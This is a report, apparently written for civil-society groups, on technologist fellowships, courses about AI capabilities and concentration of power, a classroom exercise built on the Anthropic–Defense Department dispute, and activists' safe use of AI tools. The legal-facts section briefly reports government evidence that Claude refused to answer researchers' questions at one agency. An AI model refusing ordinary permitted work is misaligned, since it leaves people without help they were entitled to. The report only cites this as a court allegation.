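Programmes that place technologists in civil-liberties groups now seem scarce. The clearest recent example is Mozilla's Tech + Society Fellowship. The Mozilla Foundation launched it in October 2020 to place technologists from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East in local groups. Hosts have included the Katiba Institute, which works on human rights in Kenya, and Centro Prodh in Mexico. In Britain, BRAID, a research programme on responsible AI, has 17 fellows working with partners that include advocacy groups, companies and public bodies, according to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*. These fellows are researchers on joint projects, so they may not suit a group that needs someone to do its own technical work. Such a group will probably have to ask a foundation to pay for a placement designed around its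 needs.

Placements in the other direction, in which a campaigner or lawyer spends time in a technical organisation, are rare, and no established programme seems to offer them. This is a pity, because the employee would bring new skills back to the group, whereas a visiting technologist takes most of their expertise with them when they leave. For example, a lawyer could spend three months with a team that audits algorithms and learn how to brief such a team and question its results. The group would need money to cover the lawyer's usual work. A stay inside an AI company could teach just as much, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent the lawyer from using any of it.

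### Evidence from placements in government

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest large programme. It began in 1973 with seven fellows in Congress, according to the STPF alumni network's *Who We Are*. It now places scientists and engineers across the federal government, with 281 fellows in 2024–25 and 4,645 alumni, as AAAS's *Program History* records. These numbers show that a programme can last fifty years and that agencies keep accepting fellows, but not what the fellows would have done otherwise or whether the agencies made better decisions.

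TechCongress is smaller and closer to what a civil-society group would need. It had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them (27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The programme regards these hires as the best sign of success, because an office that pays for a technologist from its own budget must think the work worthwhile.

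In 2018 the consultant David Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors for TechCongress. Seven of the fellows had drafted or worked on letters from members of Congress, six had prepared hearings and only two had worked on bills. Supervisors especially valued having a fellow in meetings with lobbyists, where someone who knew how a product worked could tell when a lobbyist was exaggerating. A rights group could use a fellow the same way in meetings with a supplier or a police force.

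One fellow with policy experience attributed success to being an activist more than a technologist. Another warned against overconfidence on technical subjects outside one's own field. Both points suggest that hosts should look for someone who knows the particular technology and can judge what is politically achievable. Shorr's evaluation is useful for understanding how fellows work, but it is weak evidence on whether the programme is effective, because Shorr did not set out to find weaknesses and had no comparison group.

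The lack of a comparison matters because these programmes choose people who would probably do well anyway. If a programme picks six people from 553 for their skill and commitment, most of them will have impressive careers even if the placement does nothing for them, so counting their later successes credits the placement with the effects of selection.

The Rappaport fellowship, a public-service programme in Boston, shows how large this effect can be. Liebman, Poftak and colleagues (2015) compared 141 former fellows with 131 runners-up who had narrowly missed a place, and found that 34% of the fellows worked in the public sector, compared with 22.1% of the runners-up. If the runners-up are a fair comparison, about two thirds of the fellows in public jobs would have been there without the fellowship. The difference of 12 percentage points is still worthwhile, but because the groups were small,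 the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 percentage points.

The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* found a stronger effect in a larger sample of more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes. The researchers compared how employment changed from before the fellowship to after it for fellows and for finalists who did not take part. This method removes any difference between the groups that stays the same over time. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap later shrank but remained eight years after the fellowship began.

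The method can't rule out that selectors chose people whose careers were already about to advance, but the size and persistence of the effect make it hard to attribute entirely to selection. The more serious limit for civil society is that most small charities, unlike governments, have no permanent jobs for fellows to move into. The study also measures careers, and a fellow can stay in public service for decades without the host organisation gaining any new skills.

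Not all technology fellows stay, either. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes a study of federal programmes that found about 20% of fellows had become suppliers to the government within two years. The researchers relied on sources such as LinkedIn and could not trace a surprising number of the others. One explanation they offer is that people may treat a fellowship as a career break because programmes advertise it as a short "tour of duty". A host that hopes to keep its fellow should say so in the advertisement.

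### How a research fellowship differs

A research fellowship pays someone to study a question, and the researcher may never work inside a civil-society group. The Global AI & Market Power Fellowships are a recent example. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* (2024) offered $500,000 in total, with up to $70,000 for each individual or team. Organisations could not apply, but applicants could have a host, according to the Fund's *FAQ*.

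The European AI & Society Fund chose eight teams, 14 people in all, from 201 applicants. The grants listed in its *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* total about $479,000, or roughly $60,000 per team and $34,000 per person. One economist set out to examine public software code to measure which AI models developers use. A team of three journalists investigated whether trading algorithms help fix prices in Europe's energy market. Other fellows studied military uses of AI, the market for training data and the large cloud companies' investments in AI start-ups.

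The main output is a joint report. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power* summarises the report's argument that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control cloud computing, dominate the distribution of AI models and shape start-ups by investing in them. It adds that each investment and offer of cloud credits deepens dependence on these companies. This is useful to groups that want to challenge the companies' dominance, but the summary mentions no regulator or court that has used the findings.

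The fellowships produced findings that any civil-society group can read, but most groups will be no better at producing such findings themselves. Margarida Silva's project is a partial exception. Silva already worked at SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, and colleagues there helped with the research, so some of the skill may stay. A research fellow suits a group that needs an answer to one question, while a group that will face similar questions every year has more to gain from a placement, because the skill is more likely to remain in the group.

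This was the European AI & Society Fund's first fellowship programme, and the Fund has published its lessons for other funders. The Fund's *What we learned from our renewals process* reports that staff found it very helpful to separate primary from secondary selection criteria when deciding which grants to renew, and that they used the same approach for the fellowships. In a placement, the primary criterion would be whether the candidate can do the task that the host has defined, and a famous former employer would matter much less.

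### Whose views the expert brings

A funder that pays for an expert may also influence what the host thinks. This criticism became prominent in October 2023, when Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI and was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Critics argued that the fellows drew lawmakers' attention towards those risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that the resulting rules would favour leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder's circle.

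Horizon replied that fellows work for the offices that host them and that it does not direct their policy work. This answers the charge that a funder gives fellows instructions, but a funder can also have influence by choosing people who already share its concerns, training them before they start and helping them find their next job. An office that asks for an AI adviser, however, has its own views and can ignore the advice. Nobody appears to have compared the positions of offices with and without fellows, so the size of the effect is unknown.

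The same kind of selection happened openly in the programmes described above. Mozilla's first round of selection kept only applicants whose main interest was protecting the open web, and most hosts were already in Ford's portfolio. The call for the AI & Market Power Fellowships was for research on "avenues for challenging market power", which presupposes a problem to challenge. The hosts and fellows mostly shared the funders' aims. TechCongress is more neutral, encouraging offices to work on technology policy without telling them which issues to choose.

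The conflict is sharper when the money comes from a company that the host may need to criticise. From 2008, the Google Policy Fellowship paid students to spend a summer at public-interest groups working on internet policy. The groups supervised the students, who were unlikely to change an organisation's position in ten weeks. But a group that relies on free help each summer has a reason to avoid offending the company that funds it, even if the company never asks for anything. An AI watchdog should therefore worry more about losing a programme it depends on than about one fellow's opinions.

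A host can limit the risk by choosing the fellow and the work itself, rather than leaving this to the funder, and by refusing to let the funder see drafts. It should also name the funder on anything the fellow helps write. Supervisors should ask which questions the fellow is not raising, since a shared blind spot is harder to notice than open advocacy.

### What a year costs, and when to hire instead

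The table estimates the full cost of a 12-month placement in the United States. The first figure is Mozilla's average. The rest are assumptions, with the host's staff time valued at $60 an hour.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend and supplements | Mozilla's average for fellowships ending in 2019 | $117,000 |
| Recruitment and programme staff | Assumed | $12,000 |
| Equipment and travel | Assumed | $6,000 |
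| Supervision | 165 hours | $9,900 |
| Colleagues' help and training | 90 hours | $5,400 |
| Handover | 80 hours | $4,800 |
| Total | | $155,100 |

Mozilla's average is too high for a one-year estimate because some of its fellowships lasted longer, but prices have risen since 2019. For comparison, Coding it Forward charges hosts $25,000 for ten weeks, including salary and programme costs. It places students and other new technologists in American government offices. At that rate, a year would cost $130,000, close to the $129,000 in the first two rows.

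The host's own share is 335 hours of staff time, valued at $20,100. That is more than eight 40-hour weeks, which a small group will notice even though it isn't billed for them. Funders should offer to pay for this time.

Suppose the group could instead hire someone on a salary of $100,000, plus 25% for taxes and benefits. Recruitment costs $10,000, equipment and travel cost the same as for the fellow, and supervision falls to 100 hours a year after the first year. Both the fellow and the employee lose about a month's work while learning the job and another during handover.

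| Arrangement | Total cost | Productive months | Cost per productive month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month placement | $155,100 | 10 | $15,510 |
| Employee who leaves after one year | $161,100 | 10 | $16,110 |
| Employee who stays two years | $298,100 | 22 | $13,550 |
| Employee who stays three years | $435,100 | 34 | $12,797 |

On these figures, a placement is slightly better value for one year of work, and an employee is better value for two years or more. Over three years, the employee remains cheaper as long as technical work fills at least 83% of a full-time job, or slightly more than four days a week. If the group had to pay a salary of more than about $125,000 to attract someone, the employee would no longer be cheaper, even over three years.

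The group may still choose the placement, because it pays only $20,100 of the cost. But a funder would pay about $135,000 for one year of help, while a three-year commitment of about $435,000 could give the group an employee who knows its cases, trains colleagues and is still there when the regulator replies.

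## Teaching AI capabilities and concentration-of-power risks

Even a group with its own technologist needs lawyers who can question that person's findings and campaigners who can explain them without exaggerating. Most of these lawyers and campaigners will never build or audit a model, but they need to know roughly what current AI systems can do, how quickly that is changing, and how someone could use AI to escape control by courts, voters or their own officials. Courses on these topics last from a few hours to a couple of months.

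### Designing the course

Organisers can judge participants' starting knowledge better by setting a short task than by asking them to rate themselves. A week before the training, each person could explain in a few sentences why a chatbot may answer the same question differently twice, and what they would ask a supplier who claims that its software spots shoplifters. Anyone who struggles can first take a two-hour introduction with no prerequisites from BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit that runs free online courses on AI.

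Mixed ability levels cause problems even in courses that participants like. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) describes a BlueDot course on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The session on models' inner workings had the best-rated reading but also drew the most complaints, because several participants found it too hard. BlueDot also often underestimated how long technical reading would take. Organisers can avoid such underestimates by asking two colleagues to try the material and time themselves.

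The learning goals need to go beyond using AI well. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four public frameworks for teaching people about AI, including those of UNESCO and the US Department of Labor. All four cover operating the tools, checking their output and using them responsibly, but have little on who controls the systems or how the public could influence them. Lund and Teel propose also teaching people to question AI systems critically and take part in governing them. Their argument is theoretical and untested on learners, but it fits civil-society work, where people may need to challenge systems they will never use.

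Training goals are more useful when written as something a participant will do, because a goal like "understand the risks of AI" is too vague to plan a session around or to check afterwards. In the invented group campaigning against police facial recognition, for example, a lawyer should be able to write five questions about the supplier's test results and explain how each answer would affect the case. A campaigner should be able to draw a diagram showing who commands the system, who could refuse to operate it and who can read its logs.

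#### Demonstrations

Before a live demonstration, participants should write down what they expect to happen. The facilitator might give a model 200 public purchasing records and ask it to find every contract for surveillance equipment, then compare the result with a list made by hand. Running the same task on a year-old model gives participants a sense of how quickly models are changing. Repeating each run a few times also helps, because one success doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

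Another demonstration deals more directly with concentration of power. The facilitator writes a few hundred messages from imaginary residents and asks the model which of them might join a protest. If the model answers, participants see how easily an official could single people out. If it refuses, they can discuss who decided that it should refuse and who could change that decision.

#### Reading evaluations

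Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits and the tests behind those claims. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 had six pages in June 2024, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 in April 2026. The newer card is too long to read in a workshop, so participants should trace a single claim back to its evidence and find out what the task was, who ran the test, how much help the model had, how many attempts it made and what the developer compared it with.

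Participants can then look for an outside check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its independent tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. If the developer and the evaluator disagree, participants should check whether their tests differed before accusing anyone of dishonesty.

News stories also make good practice. One example is the claim that Google's AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, built an operating system for $916. Participants could first list what they would want to know, such as what people did to help, what the finished system could do and whether the $916 included failed attempts. They could then read *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which uses the claim to argue for independent evaluation.

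#### Scenario exercises

In a scenario exercise, participants take the roles of companies, governments and others and decide what to do as AI improves. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, over four years. Repeatedly in these games, races between AI developers made the situation less stable and players struggled to reconcile companies' interests with national ones.

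These are the facilitators' own observations of a game whose rules shape what happens. If the designer assumes that falling behind is disastrous, players will race, and may mistake that result for evidence about the real world. The facilitator should therefore state the main assumptions at the start and replay one round with one of them changed, for example by making the strongest model available to everyone within three months instead of keeping it with one company.

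#### Work afterwards

In the last exercise in BlueDot's governance course, *Finding Your Leverage Point*, each participant chooses an action for the next 30 days, writes a six-month plan, and invites others to argue that the plan is wrong. The exercise is mainly about the participant's career. A civil-society group could keep the format but plan the organisation's actions instead, such as sending a records request, rewriting a witness statement or asking a council committee about its AI contracts. A manager should agree to the time needed before the course begins.

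People are more likely to finish this work with some support. According to Jones, the share of BlueDot participants who submitted a project rose from 36% in the March 2024 course to 50% in the June course, after BlueDot began keeping people in the same small group for their projects and giving them templates, examples and regular check-ins. BlueDot isn't sure which change helped, and the two courses had different participants, but all of the changes are easy to copy.

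### One day or several weeks

In July 2025 the ACLU held a summit on civil rights and AI that lasted less than five hours. Broadband Breakfast's *ACLU Hosts Summit on Potential Pitfalls, Promises of AI* (2025) describes panels on the role of social-justice groups in AI governance and on discrimination by AI systems. One speaker had represented a man police wrongly arrested for shoplifting, almost entirely because of a mistaken facial-recognition match. An event like this can introduce a subject and bring people together, but it gives the audience little practice.

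A one-day workshop can do more if participants spend most of it working. In six hours they could watch two demonstrations, analyze one claim, play through a short scenario and choose a next step. They should leave with a more accurate idea of what AI can do and one skill they have tried once. They probably won't be able to judge an unfamiliar technical report alone, and they won't be able to come back with problems they run into at work. A day is also too short to examine competing forecasts of AI progress, so the facilitator should present them as unsettled.

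BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* takes about 40 hours, spread over six weeks or six full days. Each of its six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour online discussion in a small group. The six-week version is probably better for working staff, because it gives them time to read, try something in their job and ask about it at the next session.

Some people stop attending longer courses, though. In BlueDot's June 2024 course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session. At the $60 an hour used above for a host's staff time, even a free 40-hour course costs $2,400 a person, compared with $360 for a six-hour workshop. Sending ten people on the full course would take 400 hours. If a group instead sent two people and had them run a six-hour workshop for the other eight, it would take 140 hours plus preparation. That seems the better choice for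 most small groups, provided the two are willing to teach.

### Three programmes and their results

#### The Global Majority AI Fellowship

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* offered to take civil-society experts to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Applicants had to live in a country that receives development aid. The foundation's Washington office would pay for flights and up to three nights' accommodation, and help with accreditation. Fellows would write a short statement on what they hoped the meeting would discuss, post about it on social media and reflect on the experience. The foundation also encouraged them to take part in activities before the second session, in New York in May 2027.

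The fellowship offers access to a meeting and a network but little formal teaching. It suits someone who already knows the subject and couldn't otherwise afford to go. The call for applications does not explain how the foundation will judge what fellows learned or influenced. A host organisation could add its own test by asking its fellow to choose one passage of policy to change and one delegation to persuade. The ten months before New York leave time to check whether the delegation acted.

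#### The Nigeria AI Collective

The Nigeria AI Collective teaches people in Nigeria, in stages. According to allAfrica, the collective has more than 600 members, in separate tracks for civil-society groups, journalists, researchers, technologists and students. Members first learned together, and civil-society groups then planned and ran joint advocacy projects. The Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, which leads the civil-society track, next chose seven organisations, including a disability foundation and a centre for media literacy, for grants to run their own projects. Each project lasts only weeks, and the organisations will share what they learn with the other members.

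Holding joint projects before awarding grants makes sense. The projects let a small group practise beside a stronger one, and let the organisers see who does the work. Organisations with grants then have to apply what they learned to their own subjects without their partners. So far the evidence covers only activity and intentions, because the membership figure is a count of people who joined and the grants have only just begun. If the seven groups do well, that may be partly because the organisers picked groups that were already capable.

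Local content matters as much as the order. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a Nigerian bill on AI use that requires risk assessments but, unlike the EU's AI Act, does not sort systems by level of risk. Nigerian campaigners would learn more from proposing an amendment to that bill than from memorising the European categories. The paper also cites figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, so a course that relies on weekly video calls will exclude some of the people it is meant for.

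#### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot has taught far more people than the other two programmes and published more about the results. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the organisation has trained 12,000 people across all its subjects, and recent participants in its 25-hour introductory course include lawyers and community organisers. BlueDot's governance course is for people who want to influence how governments and companies handle the most advanced AI. It begins with system cards and independent evaluations, then covers policy proposals. BlueDot Impact's *The Proposal Landscape* lists a unit on AI races and concentration of power. The course relies heavily on American examples, so a group elsewhere would need to add material on its own country's law.

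Attendance is the easiest result to count. To earn a certificate from the 2025 version, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track*, people had to attend all five discussions and complete the independent work. An employer can take the certificate as proof of effort, but not of skill. High ratings aren't strong evidence of skill either. In the June 2024 technical course, the readings for every session but one had an average rating above 4, yet Jones judged the teaching of skills such as critical thinking to be only "okay, but not excellent".

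Jones found stronger signs that people had gained knowledge. In interviews, most could recall the gist of the main techniques. Judges rated 56% of submitted projects as high quality, which amounts to 28% of everyone on the course. The projects are the best evidence of ability in BlueDot's account, because participants had to produce something. But participants did no similar task at the start, so some may already have been able to do it.

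BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows up 342 people who received places in 2022. BlueDot estimates that 18 worked on AI safety when they were accepted and 123 did so about two years later. Of the additional 105, 85 had already said they wanted such a career. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would not be in the field without the course.

At £440 a place, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of those 20 people. That is cheap if the estimate is right, but BlueDot evaluated its own course, without a comparison group, while the field was growing quickly. Having a job in AI safety also doesn't mean that someone is doing useful work. The results come from a technical course for individuals, so they are weak evidence of whether training would make a union or a legal charity better at its job.

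Randomised trials could provide better evidence. *Evaluation Academy* (2025) describes a trial in which the British government's Evaluation Task Force randomly chose which civil servants took a course immediately and which waited. The two main measures were participants' confidence in teaching others and the size of their professional network. A civil-society programme with more applicants than places could use the same design but measure performance, for instance by asking both groups to assess an unfamiliar claim by a supplier.

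### The dispute over what to teach

Longview Philanthropy invited proposals for training and workshops in 2026 and wants them to focus on extreme concentration of power rather than existing inequalities or technology policy in general. It thinks AI could plausibly surpass the best human experts at nearly all mental work by the end of the decade. If that happens, a course that covers only current systems will soon be out of date.

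The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that a handful of companies already hold unaccountable power. It points to more than a decade of harm from automated decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and criminal justice. It also argues that claims about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work, help the companies avoid scrutiny by making their plans seem inevitable. AI Now wants people to ask who benefits from AI and whether to accept it at all, and regards debates about hypothetical futures as a distraction.

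Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They are open to changing existing rules, and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe. They also call for more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from widely available AI.

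AI Now and Longview disagree partly about evidence. AI Now can point to people whom automated systems have already harmed, while Longview has to rely on trends and reasoning about events that haven't happened. Documented cases are the better guide to what institutions do with AI today, but we may learn little from them about what a government could do once it no longer needed its staff. AI Now's technical claims go out of date quickly, and its 2025 statement that AI often fails at basic tasks needs checking against current models before anyone repeats it. Its argument about power doesn't depend on that statement, since AI Now says the danger exists whether or not the technology works well.

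Another disagreement is whether institutions will slow the adoption of AI. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that most schools, hospitals and courts will change more slowly than the models do, though an institution with a determined leader may be an exception. In February 2026 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic three days to accept new terms for military use of Claude. After the company refused, the department allowed up to 180 days for removing Anthropic's products. A course should examine both the quick decision and the slow practical change that followed.

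A fair syllabus would take something specific from each:

| Source | What to teach | Applied to police facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Documented harm, who owns the systems, and the option of refusing them | Wrongful arrests, the supplier's contract, and the case for a ban |
| Longview Philanthropy | What happens to existing checks if AI becomes far more capable | A system that could follow every resident with almost no staff |
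| Kapoor and colleagues | The steps between a new ability and its effects, and which institutions need reform | Procurement votes, limits on keeping data, and how fast a court can act |

A six-session course could spend one session on each of the three approaches and one each on reading evaluations, a scenario and the group's own plans. The facilitator should ask participants what they would expect in the next 18 months if each view were right, and keep the answers to review later. Participants don't need to agree with any of the views, but they should be able to explain each one in a way that its supporters would accept.

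BlueDot aims partly to motivate participants, and Jones counts it as a common failure when they don't grasp the importance of catastrophic risks. That is reasonable for an organisation that wants more people to work on those risks. A civil-liberties group should know about this aim before sending its staff on the course, and may want to add a reading from AI Now.

### A half-day exercise on surveillance and autonomous weapons

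The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a good subject for an exercise because neither side's position fully protects against concentration of power. If Anthropic sets the limits, a private firm decides what an elected government may do with its technology, but if the department sets them, the people who want to use the system also control the restrictions on it.

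#### The facts

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's petition for a rehearing. According to the petition, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and asked that September for it to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

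Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the department's term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a product from its own systems and its contractors' work.

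The department's reasons included the refusal itself and Anthropic's ability to change the model. It also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the raid on Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no hidden way to switch Claude off. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government also had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

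Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had used two laws. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled for the company under one of them. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

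#### The legal questions

The central question is whether a supplier needs a hostile motive to be a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case refers to the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, whereas the 2018 law covers "any person". The majority in Washington therefore held that Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deliberate and deceptive acts such as sabotage, but not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms.

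Participants should also consider whether the department punished Anthropic for its views. The California judge found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. The appeals court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Anthropic also questioned whether the procedure was fair, since the department acted before hearing its objections. The appeals court held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost.

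The appeals court decided whether the department could exclude a supplier but left open whether a particular kind of surveillance or weapon would be lawful. Participants need to see that "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and that the law may permit an agency to buy data it would need a warrant to collect. The department's own weapons directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and participants can discuss what is appropriate when a system picks targets faster than anyone can review them.

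#### Roles and timetable

The exercise works with 15 to 20 people in five teams: the department, Anthropic, a contractor that has built Claude into its software, staff of a congressional oversight committee, and a civil-liberties organisation. The facilitator should assign the roles at random so that people don't simply argue for what they already believe. Each team gets the same two-page summary of the facts and a card describing its own problem. The contractor, for example, can't see how the department uses its software and has 180 days to replace the model.

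| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | Read the summary and mark each statement as agreed, disputed or opinion |
| 0:30–1:00 | Watch a model sort invented messages, then discuss what would change with millions of real ones |
| 1:00–2:00 | Negotiate a contract clause on surveillance and weapons |
| 2:00–2:15 | Break |
| 2:15–3:00 | Argue both sides of the "any person" question before a panel of three participants |
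| 3:00–3:30 | Revise the clause for a new supplier that accepts every demand and a model that can replace most analysts |
| 3:30–4:00 | Choose one action for each participant's own organisation |

The clause has to state who decides whether a use breaks the rules, what logs the department keeps, who outside the department may read them, and what happens after a breach. Teams often agree on a principle and leave out these details, so the facilitator should not accept a clause without them.

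The change at 3:00 matters most for concentration of power. The company's refusal is no longer a check, and most of the analysts who might have objected are gone. Teams have to work out which checks remain, which may be a judge, a committee with access to the logs or a model trained to refuse unlawful orders. Judge Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and risking the label, so the scenario isn't far-fetched.

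#### What participants should be able to do

Afterwards, each person should be able to explain in five minutes why two courts reached different results on the same facts, and to distinguish what a court found from what it thought reasonable. The appeals court accepted that the department's concern about Claude failing during an operation was reasonable, which is different from finding that Claude would fail. A campaigner who misses that difference will mislead people by overstating or understating what the court decided.

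Participants should then be able to apply the lesson to a local case. To test this, the facilitator could describe a city whose police want a supplier to lift its ban on identifying protesters, and give everyone 30 minutes to write a page on who could stop this and which records to request. Two colleagues can mark the answers against a list agreed in advance. Groups outside the United States should replace the argument about American statutes with one about their own procurement law.

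### Keeping the material current

BlueDot's governance course shows how quickly this material changes. The reading list for *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* relied on essays from 2022 and 2023 about why advanced AI might be hard to control and how governments might regulate it. The 2025 fast-track version took 15 hours, an undated course list gives the length as 25 hours, and the current version takes 40. BlueDot still marks some pages on contested questions as unfinished, including one on how much direct control governments should have over artificial general intelligence.

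Claims about AI capabilities go out of date fastest. As of November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This is a useful measure to teach because anyone can understand a rejected paper and the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly. A slide that says "AI can't do research" would leave out the date and the kind of task, and a newer model could soon prove it wrong.

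A small group can keep its course current with a simple routine:

- Put a date, a model's name and a source on every claim about what AI can do, and stop using the claim after three months unless someone has checked it again.
- Once a month, have a named person spend half an hour looking through METR's new reports and the latest system cards.
- Every three months, run the demonstrations again with the same instructions on a current model, save the results and rewrite any lesson that they contradict.
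- On the day before a session, check whether any court case or bill in it has moved.

The monthly and quarterly checks would take about 18 hours a year if each quarterly review lasts three hours, which would cost $1,080 at $60 an hour. Former participants can share the work. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club* discusses a new paper or proposal each week and opens with a summary for people who haven't read it. A monthly version would be enough for most groups, and members could take turns reporting what has changed and which slide to replace.

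## Training groups to use AI tools safely

A campaigner may understand how a government could use AI to watch protesters and still paste a witness's name into a chatbot. Training in AI tools has to cover which tasks a group can give to AI, how staff check the results, and who else can read what they enter.

### Tasks and the checks they need

| Task | What a tool can do | What a person must still check |
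|---|---|---|
| Searching released records | Find the passages that bear on a question | Open the original page behind every finding, and read a random sample of the pages the tool discarded |
| Tracking government purchases | Pick out new tenders and contracts, such as those for surveillance equipment | Confirm in the official register that the agency signed the contract, with whom and for how much |
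| Translation | Produce a working draft in minutes | Ask a fluent speaker to check names, numbers, negatives and legal terms |
| Case files | Summarise a file and build a timeline | Compare every fact with the file, and leave decisions to the caseworker |
| Simple software | Write a website, form or database | Ask a programmer to test, with invented data, who can see and change the records |

People are most likely to skip checking a sample of the pages an AI tool discarded. Suppose a tool marks 3,800 of 4,000 released pages as irrelevant, and a researcher reads 150 of those at random and finds nothing useful. The group can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the discarded pages matter, but that could still be as many as 76 pages. The search is good enough for deciding where to look first, but it doesn't justify telling a court that no relevant document exists.

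Some groups already use AI to track public spending. In CIVICUS's *Civil Society Deployment of AI*, a Nigerian organisation describes a tool that looks for signs of corruption in audit reports and drafts petitions to anti-corruption agencies. A lawyer should still read each petition, because an accusation against a named official must be both true and legally sound.

Translation tools work much better in some languages than others. The Centre Stage Media Arts Foundation in Zimbabwe told CIVICUS that free AI tools mostly use English, while its audiences are more comfortable in local languages. Before relying on a tool, a group could have it translate 20 passages from its own material and ask a fluent speaker to check the results.

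People who can't program can now build simple software by "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI model write it. The result may work in a demonstration and still let any visitor download a group's whole membership list. The programmer who tests it should try to reach records that an ordinary user shouldn't see.

### The Human Rights Foundation's programme

The Human Rights Foundation, an American non-profit that focuses on dictatorships, runs one of the best-documented programmes for teaching activists these skills. It launched a homepage for its AI work in May 2025, Pressenza reported. Until January 2026 it mainly investigated how dictators use AI and funded developers of open-source tools for activists.

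Then OpenClaw, open-source software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, became popular. It lets people run a personal AI agent with whichever model they choose. The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) describes OpenClaw's rise as the moment when the foundation decided it could do the most good by helping activists use AI. The change was probably more gradual, since the foundation had already funded a course for beginners in November 2025, and it sponsored its first hackathon, a short contest to build software, in mid-January.

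#### Agent Camp and the hackathons

The Human Rights Foundation's main course is Agent Camp, which it runs in person with a company called Finite. In San Diego from 5 to 8 May 2026, activists set up their own coding and personal agents using the open-source programs Hermes, OpenClaw and OpenCode, according to the foundation's *HRF Sponsors Second Edition of AI Hack for Freedom in Nashville, TN* (2026). *We launched our AI program at HRF in early 2025* (2026), a post from inside the programme, says Finite creates the course and makes the AI product that activists learn to use. The company therefore gains if they keep using it. A group considering the course should ask whether participants can later move their agents and files to another supplier.

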